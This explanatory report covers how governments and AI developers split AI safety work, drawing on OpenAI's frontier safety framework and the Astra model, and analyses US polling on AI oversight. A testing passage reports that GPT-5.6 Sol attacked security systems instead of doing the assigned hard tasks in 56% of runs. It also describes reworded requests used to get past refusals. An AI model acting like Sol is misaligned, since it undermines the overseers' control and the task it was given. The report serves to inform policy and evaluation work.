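# How governments and AI companies share responsibility for AI safety, and what the public wants

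## Safety protocols and the five jobs to be divided

Governments and AI companies share responsibility for keeping advanced AI safe, but they have not settled who should do which part of the work. The question mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a country's computer networks, or it could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Only a handful of companies train these models. The company that trains a model and decides how to release it is its developer. Two of the best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

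To prevent this, developers write safety protocols, which are stated procedures for testing, securing, releasing or withdrawing an AI model to limit harm. The early ones were company documents not backed by law. California and the European Union have since passed laws under which the largest developers must account for their procedures, so a protocol can now be both a company's private policy and part of its legal compliance.

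Any safety protocol involves five jobs: writing the protocol, testing the model, deciding whether to release it, reporting incidents, and enforcing the rules. Most disputes over AI safety policy are about who should do one of these jobs.

### A threshold, a test and a consequence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because in 2026 a model crossed one of its highest thresholds for the first time. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

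In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also reaches the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

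The test begins with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets in advance a score that signals the model may have crossed the threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would also try to get around refusals. If doubt remains, OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as attacks staged by human experts or trials by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then judges the evidence as a whole, so no score decides the matter by itself.

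If the model has crossed the Critical line, the rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for that level. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions.

The first real case under this rule came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the testers built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than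 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI partly halted development. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before the formal finding, once it considered its new security requirements to be in place. It released Astra on 3 September, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities open only to a restricted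 group, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on when one considers the threshold to have been crossed and on what counts as having specified a safeguard, both of which OpenAI decided itself.

### What each job involves

Writing the protocol includes choosing its definitions, which largely determine the risks it covers. OpenAI, for example, uses two very different thresholds for the same models. For its own purposes, it counts harm as severe when thousands of people are killed or gravely injured. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its duties under Californian and European rules, covers risks that include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

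A company that writes its own safety protocol can also change it. In 2025 OpenAI stated that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was still under way on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. Anthropic also amends its protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). In April 2026 it clarified the wording of one threshold that readers had found unclear. That amendment looks harmless, and a protocol that nobody could revise would soon be useless in this field. Still, few regulated industries are free to change their rules as they approach the limits those rules set.

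Testing covers the safeguards as well as the model's abilities. In OpenAI's trials, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that testers had disguised or reworded to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also gave the models very hard tasks alongside security systems that they could attack instead of doing the work. Sol, without its usual production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no figure to compare these results with, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 text for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the measures against misuse.

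At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without it, though the board of directors has a committee to review leadership's decisions and can reverse them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. Leadership can also use this power to hold a model back. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

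Under the Frontier Governance Framework, incident reporting begins inside OpenAI. Staff first detect a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee's warning or a user's complaint. They then grade its severity, investigate, and determine whether any law requires the company to report it. The developer is therefore usually the first to know about an incident and the first to classify it. The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong.

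Enforcing means making somebody stop, which can happen quickly inside a company. Help Net Security reported that by August 2026 OpenAI expected its teams to pause any activity that had set off a serious security alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Employees can also report breaches of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI promises to investigate and correct. But only a law, not the framework, can give people outside the company the power to fine it, stop a training run or recall a model.

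### Why neither side can easily do all five

A government would lack the resources to do everything itself. Developers hold the models, including the versions that don't refuse requests, which serious testing requires, and the computing power to run them. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors, which gives some idea of how much computing power close supervision takes. Developers also employ most of the people who understand these systems. Britain and the United States have set up government institutes to test models, but the institutes depend on developers for access.

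Companies also lack legal force, which matters even to a well-meaning company because its rivals may not mean well. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that on 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed common industry standards so that more careful developers would not lose ground. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the proposal left open who would enforce such limits and what part governments might play. The proposal also relied on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but OpenAI's published figures came from its own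 internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Enforcing a common standard would require an independent body with access to all the competing companies.

Governments also know things that companies may not. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult the US government on nuclear safeguards. Although a company can test whether its model explains how to culture a bacterium, it cannot easily tell which piece of weapons physics a hostile state still needs, because that information is secret.

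A public mandate also matters. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that even well-designed oversight can meet resistance if the public does not regard the overseer as legitimate, so they polled Americans on whom they would trust. The Safety Advisory Group is unelected. OpenAI's own leaders hold that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and a company cannot make that decision for society.

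### Four forms of regulation

The five jobs make it possible to tell apart four arrangements that people often run together under the word "regulation".

| Form | Writing | Testing | Deciding on release | Reporting incidents | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Company | Company | Company | Company, if it chooses | Company |
| Voluntary agreement | Company, with promises to a government | Company, and government by invitation | Company | Company, as far as it has promised | Nobody can compel |
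| Co-regulation | Law sets the duty; industry helps with the detail | Company, with outside checks | Company, within the law | Company, by legal duty | Government |
| Direct regulation | Government | Government, or testers it approves | Government, for example by licence | Company, by legal duty | Government |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a voluntary framework, which is a form of self-regulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a form of co-regulation, because the law imposes the duty and the company sets the procedure. Direct regulation of frontier models exists mainly in proposals. Sargent and colleagues describe one in which developers could train or run such models only at certified national centres, monitored like nuclear plants. Real arrangements mix these forms. OpenAI, for example, applies both a self-regulatory protocol and a co-regulatory one to the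 same models.

### The case for sharing, and the case against

The main argument for sharing responsibility is that companies have more expertise than governments and can act faster. Schuett and colleagues make this argument in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They propose that the law begin with broad principles, such as that developers must reduce the risks of frontier models to an acceptable level, and leave most of the detail to the companies, because detailed rules written too early would probably be the wrong ones. In the case of Astra, twenty-seven days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the model's release, too little time for any legislature to write a technical standard for it. The paper makes this approach conditional on regulators and independent third parties closely watching how companies apply the principles, and on governments urgently building up their own competence.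 The rules should probably become more specific as that competence grows.

Dean Ball is more confident that governments can manage with the capacity they have. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that so few firms build frontier models that governments can use the law to keep track of them without a massive increase in state capacity, and that good practice adopted by the leading firms is likely to become the benchmark for the rest. He may be right that there are few firms to watch, but knowing which five or six they are is easy compared with judging whether a 91.5% refusal rate is good enough.

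The main argument against sharing is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The paper adds that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, where companies know much more than their regulators and where a few firms hold most of the resources. AI has all of these features. Anderljung and colleagues support regulation, but they acknowledge in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that if private companies hold the expertise, rules that draw on it will tend to favour them. They recommend institutions built to resist private influence, and early advice from academics and civil society.

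On this account, regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and the document's top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold from the company's private framework almost word for word. The definition may well be a good one, but it passed from the company's policy into its legal compliance, and a regulator without its own experts would struggle to propose a better one. This is the main difficulty for Schuett and colleagues' scheme, which works only if the state learns quickly and from someone other than the firms it oversees.

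A related objection is that testers face commercial pressure. Sargent and colleagues note that competition pushes firms to put speed and market share before caution. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The report is therefore weak evidence, and the delays to Astra are evidence that safety staff sometimes prevail over the release schedule. The usual remedy for commercial pressure is to bring in testers whom the developer does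 not employ. The Preparedness Framework also provides for these testers when OpenAI thinks that a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

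## Whom Americans want in charge: government, companies or both

Most Americans want someone other than the developer to check advanced AI systems before release. They agree much less on who should write the rules or run the systems, and their answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Companies come first in some surveys and the government in others. In two surveys that offered independent experts as an answer, more people chose the experts than chose either companies or the government.

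All of these surveys are American, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* describes a global study in which Americans differed from people in other Western countries on who should regulate AI.

### A partnership to run the most capable systems

For the poll by Sargent and colleagues, RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through its American Life Panel, a standing group of survey respondents, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. RAND initiated the poll and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which reported the first results, on rivalry with China. The findings on oversight came out only in July 2026, but respondents had answered more than a year before OpenAI's warning about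 Astra.

RAND first asked how important it was that a responsible entity, "such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization", monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% gave the top score and 78% gave at least a 6. RAND then asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" and offered seven answers in random order:

- the US government
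- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

Respondents could choose only one answer, and the most common was "None of the above." More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans trust collaborative institutions to oversee AI.

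Half of the people with a preference is less than half of the public. If a third of the sample had chosen "none of the above", for instance, half of the remainder would be only a third of all adults. Also, only the public-private partnership clearly puts companies and government together. A multinational partnership, as the paper describes it, is mainly cooperation among governments, for example through an international agency that licenses operators and inspects the sites where developers train models. The combined figure therefore shows that many Americans would rather not leave the job to a single actor, but not that they want companies to share it.

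What people meant by "none of the above" is also unclear. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, and some respondents probably meant that, since the list had no "don't know" option. But someone who distrusted every institution on the list would have chosen the same answer, as would someone who wanted an independent non-profit, which RAND had just mentioned as a possible overseer but left off the list. Independent experts do well in other surveys, so this omission may matter a good deal.

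RAND used the phrase "manage and operate" in its survey because people probably find it easier to say who should run a system than to judge a scheme of governance. In the public-private partnerships that the paper describes, technology companies, universities and public laboratories could run powerful models jointly under shared security rules. Under today's voluntary agreements and co-regulation, the developer runs its own models. An American who wanted OpenAI to go on running its models under strict federal law could reasonably have answered "private firms", "the US government" or "a public-private partnership", so the survey is weak evidence of whom Americans want to write safety rules.

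### Who chooses a public-private partnership

Sargent and colleagues also examined which kinds of people chose which institution. They used a multinomial logit regression, which estimates how each characteristic shifts the odds of choosing one answer over a baseline answer, holding the other characteristics constant. The baseline here is "none of the above". The results table does not label it as the baseline, but it is the only one of the seven answers without its own column, and Sargent and colleagues interpret positive coefficients as a preference for some institution over "none of the above".

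For the public-private partnership, the model has this form:

ln [P(partnership) ÷ P(none of the above)] = −3.573 + 0.942 × (male) + 1.075 × (income of $100,000 or more) + 0.023 × (importance of oversight) + other terms

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For men, e^0.942 is about 2.57, so a man's odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times those of an otherwise similar woman. For households with $100,000 or more, e^1.075 is about 2.93, compared with households below $25,000. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If a woman was half as likely to choose the partnership as "none of the above", her odds were 0.5. The model would give a similar man odds of about 1.3, making him slightly more likely to choose the partnership than "none of the above".

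The table gives the odds ratios for the four main answers. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Answer, against "none of the above" | Each extra point for the importance of oversight | Men, against women | $100,000 or more, against under $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23* | 1.38* | 2.25* |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02 | 2.57* | 2.93* |
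| US government | 1.12* | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Private firms | 0.91* | 2.58* | 1.17 |

Men were about as strongly drawn to private firms as to public-private partnerships. Higher income was linked only to support for the two partnerships. The regression doesn't include education or party, so some of the income effect may be due to education.

More surprisingly, people who rated oversight as more important were hardly more likely to choose a public-private partnership over "none of the above" (1.02), and the small difference could easily be chance. The same ratings did predict every other answer. People who rated oversight higher leaned towards a multinational partnership and the US government, and away from private firms, foreign governments and having no oversight.

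Sargent and colleagues do not explain this. One plausible explanation is that a public-private partnership includes both the overseer and the overseen. The coefficient for the US government is 0.111 and that for private firms is −0.097. Their average is 0.007, close to the 0.023 for the partnership, as we would expect if people who want oversight liked the government half of a partnership and disliked the company half. The finding counts against treating support for a public-private partnership as support for stricter supervision. Partnerships could still be popular among people who care about oversight, if they are equally popular among everyone else.

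### Rules from government or industry, tests from outsiders

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a nationally representative survey of adults that Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. When Gallup asked who should create the rules for companies that develop AI, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together on a shared set of rules. Only 16% thought each company should be free to make its own.

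These figures add up to 123%, so some people gave more than one answer. The totals cannot establish that about half of Americans want government and industry to write the rules together, because the share who wanted both government rules and shared company rules could be anywhere from 7% to 53%. It would be 53% if everyone who wanted shared company rules also wanted government rules. It must be at least 7% because the two groups, at 54% and 53%, add up to 107%.

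The range may be narrower. Vigers and Lall also report that 97% of Americans want AI safety to be subject to some rules. If these are the people who chose at least one of the three answers, then at least 10% chose both government rules and shared company rules, because the percentages for those two answers add up to 107. No more than 16% can have chosen only company-by-company rules, so at least 81% chose government rules, shared company rules or both, which means at most 26% chose both. On the same assumption, more than a quarter of Americans wanted government rules without shared industry ones. Even people who chose both may have wanted a law and a separate industry code rather than joint work.

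The preference is much clearer on who should test AI models before release. Independent experts got 72%, the government 48% and each company 37%. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have wanted both independent experts and the government to test. The 37% is low given that developers do most of the testing today. Many of those who didn't choose the companies probably object to relying on a company's tests of its own models, not to the company running them.

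Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a summary of its next survey, of 3,152 adults in June 2026, focuses on use, knowledge, trust and training, and gives no newer figures on who should make the rules. Another poll from that month suggests that more people prefer the government to companies when they have to choose. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates stronger AI safety policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% preferred standards that the federal government sets and checks, and 24% preferred standards that companies set and check themselves. The question did not offer "both" as an answer.

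### Holding companies responsible without trusting them

Companies get the most support when pollsters ask about responsibility. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May and found that 54% wanted the technology industry to have "a great deal of responsibility" for AI regulation, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. With a margin of error of three points, the industry's lead over the federal government is too small to mean much.

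Companies had a clearer lead in Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a poll of 2,840 registered voters published on 20 April. Asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% named the companies that develop it, 28% the government and 26% an independent third-party body. Democrats (41%) and Republicans (43%) were about equally likely to name companies. Voters who took part in the 2024 primaries were less likely than other voters to name companies (37% against 46%) and more likely to name an independent body (31% against 23%).

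The 43% of voters who named companies probably weren't endorsing self-regulation, because 91% of the same voters wanted at least some government regulation of AI. Even if the other 9% had all named companies, the remaining 34 percentage points would have come from people who wanted regulation. "Responsible" can mean being in charge, but it can also mean being answerable when something goes wrong. A person who thinks a chemical company is responsible for preventing spills doesn't necessarily want it to write the law on pollution.

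Young people's answers also suggest that people can expect companies to keep AI safe without trusting them to do so. In Verasight's survey, voters under 30 were the most likely to hold companies responsible, at 47%. In the RAND survey a year earlier, Gen Z was the generation least inclined to trust private firms to run advanced AI. Millennials' odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were nearly eight times those of Gen Z. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the contrast could have other causes.

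Far fewer Americans trust AI companies to regulate AI than trust independent experts. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. In its October report, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% chose independent experts outside both government and industry and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, while AI companies and an international organization each got 21%. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

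In January 2026, most registered voters (63%) also lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Yet four months later, about half of voters in another Fox News poll wanted the government to have a great deal of responsibility. Americans may think that regulating AI is the government's job but expect it to do the job badly.

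### Who has the last word on a release

In June 2026 Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults about specific powers, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives the fieldwork dates as 18 and 19 June, while its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives them as 18 to 29 June.

Support for outside checks was broad. Among respondents, 89% supported requiring companies to publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems, and the same share supported requiring independent reviewers to examine those systems before deployment. A smaller share, 80%, supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than four points on any of these measures.

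These questions made agreement easy. Respondents could support or oppose each measure, strongly or otherwise, but could not say they were unsure, and the questions mentioned no drawbacks. It would also be odd to oppose the power to block a system already "found to pose a risk", though the hard part is deciding who makes that finding.

Another question asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. Just under half (49%) chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. People with an opinion therefore favoured the government by about three to one. But the 49% is much lower than the 80% who supported a blocking power, so support for that power does not necessarily mean support for the government's judgement in every dispute.

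During a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Because the question was about one company and one administration in a public dispute, it is probably a weaker guide to public views on AI oversight in general than the question about who should have the final say.

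The last of these questions, about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves, showed suspicion of the industry. Forty-three percent said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, an answer whose wording mentioned companies shaping regulations in their own favour. Another 15% said the companies were motivated equally by public interest and self-interest, and only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public. A third said they did not have enough information to judge. Many Americans thus suspect something close to regulatory capture. A rule that suits established companies can still reduce harm, so this suspicion doesn't prove that the proposals are bad.

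### How the form of the question picks the winner

Fox News changed the form of its question on AI oversight between two polls five months apart. In the first, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 1,001 registered voters polled from 12 to 15 December 2025 each named one regulator. The technology industry led with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation at all. In May 2026 voters rated each option separately, and the industry's share nearly doubled, to 54%. Fox News used the same polling firms and methods both times, but it also changed the wording from who should regulate AI to who should have responsibility. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the question's form, though opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far in five months.

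The industry's narrow lead in December is misleading because it resulted partly from listing Congress and the president, both parts of the federal government, as separate answers. Together they got 35%, seven points more than the industry. With the states included, 61% chose some part of government.

A made-up example shows how much the question's format alone can change the result. Suppose that among 100 voters, 40 want companies in charge, with the government as their second choice. Another 30 put the government first and independent experts second, and the last 30 put experts first and the government second. If each voter names one, companies win with 40. If each names two, all 100 name the government, 60 name experts and 40 name companies, which now come last even though no voter's preferences have changed. A question that allows several answers favors the most widely acceptable option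 over the one with the most first preferences.

When a poll asks who should have "a great deal of responsibility", respondents rate each body separately, so more than one can get a majority, as the industry and the federal government both did in May. The government's score leaves out people who want it to have a moderate role. The format also doesn't measure who people think should prevail when the industry and the government disagree.

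The table lists the main results in order of the share for companies.

| Survey | Question | Answers allowed | Companies | Government | Independent experts or body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Each rated separately | 54% | Federal 51%, states 39% | – |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should create the rules? | Several | 53% shared rules, 16% each its own | 54% | – |
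| Verasight, April 2026 | Who should be primarily responsible for safety? | One | 43% | 28% | 26% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test before release? | Several | 37% | 48% | 72% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should regulate? | One | 28% | Congress 24%, president 11%, states 26% | – |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards? | One | 24% | 62% | – |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom do you most trust to regulate? | Three | 21% | New federal agency 33% | 48% |
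| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in a dispute? | One | 16% | 49% | – |

The share choosing companies ranges from 16% to 54%, and question format explains only part of the range. Verasight used single-choice questions both times, yet 43% chose companies when asked about responsibility in April and 16% did when asked about the final say in June. The role being asked about matters at least as much as the format. What people have in mind when they hear "AI", which GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* calls "a varied and shifting concept", probably does too. Verasight's April question was about the safety of AI in general, which could bring to mind a chatbot that gives bad advice, a problem most people would expect its maker to fix.

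The name of an institution can also change its appeal. RAND's "multinational partnership" did well, but only 21% of Navigator's respondents picked an international organization when the example given was one run by the United Nations. Fox News found in May 2026 that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats were on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other. RAND's finding that Americans favour multinational oversight therefore looks uncertain, at least until pollsters tell people which countries would take part and what they could decide.

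### Polls that offer "both"

Very few polls ask directly whether government and companies should work together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closest. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026 and offered "both companies and government together" as an answer to one question. Respondents did not have to choose between the two or interpret the technical term "public-private partnership". But the answer does not specify how companies and government would divide the work. It could describe a company that lets government experts test its model, or one that helps to draft a law and then obeys it.

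Fathom, a group that advocates for AI governance, reports in *AI Governance* that Americans preferred "shared decision-making" to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. The phrase does not specify who would share in the decisions, and the alternative was company control, so people who wanted the government to decide alone had no better option. AIPI's June poll described an actual arrangement, in which the federal government works with major companies so that government experts can test models before release. After hearing arguments on both sides, 59% supported the testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure. This is probably the best direct evidence of support for collaboration, but it covers only one of the five jobs and does not compare the arrangement with testing by independent experts.

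None of these pollsters asked people to choose between specific ways of dividing all five jobs, but Verasight's June figures offer some indirect evidence. In that poll, 89% supported publishing test results, 89% supported independent review and 80% supported a federal power to block releases. At least 58% must have supported all three, because the shares who did not support each one (11%, 11% and 20%) add up to 42%. Under that combination, the company tests its model and publishes the results, independent reviewers check it, and the government can stop the release. This resembles co-regulation more than a partnership of equals. The 58% is only as reliable as the three answers used to calculate it, which people gave without hearing any objections, and Verasight did not ask who should write the standard that the reviewers would apply.

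## How binding the public wants the rules to be

In a June 2026 Verasight poll, nearly nine in ten Americans wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful AI systems before deployment. When pollsters ask whether such a review should be voluntary or a legal condition of release, most Americans choose the legal condition. But most also doubt the government that would apply it, and other issues usually matter more to them when they vote.

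### Required standards and a slower pace

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. It was published on 30 September 2026, the day after technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. In the same poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. This is a weaker measure of support for binding rules, because a company's own promise could count as a guardrail. A requirement is harder to interpret as voluntary, but the question didn't specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that broke them.

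The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. At least 60% of adults must therefore both distrust the leaders and support required standards. But distrust can't fully explain the support, because at least 12% of adults, almost half of those who did not distrust the leaders, also supported the requirement.

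Most Americans would also accept slower progress. When Quinnipiac offered four views of what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Less than two weeks earlier, CBS News had reported the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel recruited by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. These answers don't show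 whether people want a law, because someone can dislike the pace of AI without wanting Congress to set it.

Other autumn polls asked about regulation directly. Navigator Research found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans backed stricter regulation. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, which MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on 2 October, found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But "more" and "stricter" are relative to today's rules, so a person who wants either could be content with a duty to publish test results or could want the government to license every model.

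### What people choose when they must give something up

The AI Policy Institute tried to separate these degrees of regulation in its June 2026 survey of likely voters. Most of its policy questions were forced choices between two policies, each presented with the main objection to it, though people could also answer that they were not sure. The objections included slower innovation, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

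AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results, ordered here by support within each format:

| Format | Option with more oversight | Alternative | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Forced choice | Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
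| Forced choice | Formal review, as for new drugs | Light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Forced choice | Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Forced choice | Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose | Mandatory safety testing before release | – | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose | Formal review before release | – | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose | National-security testing by the federal government | – | 59% | 23% |

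Support for oversight varies by 19 points across the eight questions, and much of the variation comes from the alternative each question offered. The 78% support for standards is the least informative figure, because the standards option mentioned stopping AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people would choose no regulation after reading that comparison. The question about required or voluntary review is a much better test of how binding people want the rules to be, because its options differ only in legal force. Voters still preferred required review by almost three to one, though support was lower among those aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

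The institute also asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of them would choose a ban over no rules but not over standards. Quinnipiac's finding that 30% wanted to stop development, when they could also choose to slow it, fits this pattern. A ban is therefore a second choice for many of its supporters, and quoting the 63% alone would mislead people about what voters want.

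Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports on an earlier survey by the institute, which asked 1,228 people in January 2025 about a more demanding rule that combined standards with approval from a government board before deployment. This would be close to a licence, and 73% preferred it to no regulation, which 7% chose. The institute did not ask people to choose between this rule and a lighter law, so some of its supporters might prefer the lighter law. In the same survey, only 48% preferred a ban to no regulation, which 18% chose. Transformer describes the ban simply as one on developing more powerful systems, so the later rise to 63% may be partly because the later question specified a temporary ban.

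The AI Policy Institute also campaigns for measures it polls on, and its executive director, Daniel Colson, described those in the January 2025 poll to Transformer as "core policy asks". That interest shows in how it presents some results. The institute claims in one chart's heading that every oversight measure it tested clears 65% among Republicans, but in the same document Republican support is 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies. The institute also recruits from opt-in online panels, whose members volunteer, though it says that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. Quinnipiac has no such stake and found even higher support for a requirement, so the direction of the institute's findings is probably right, though the exact margins deserve less confidence.

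### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

More Americans lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively than in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a survey of adults from 17 to 23 February in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or no confidence in companies.

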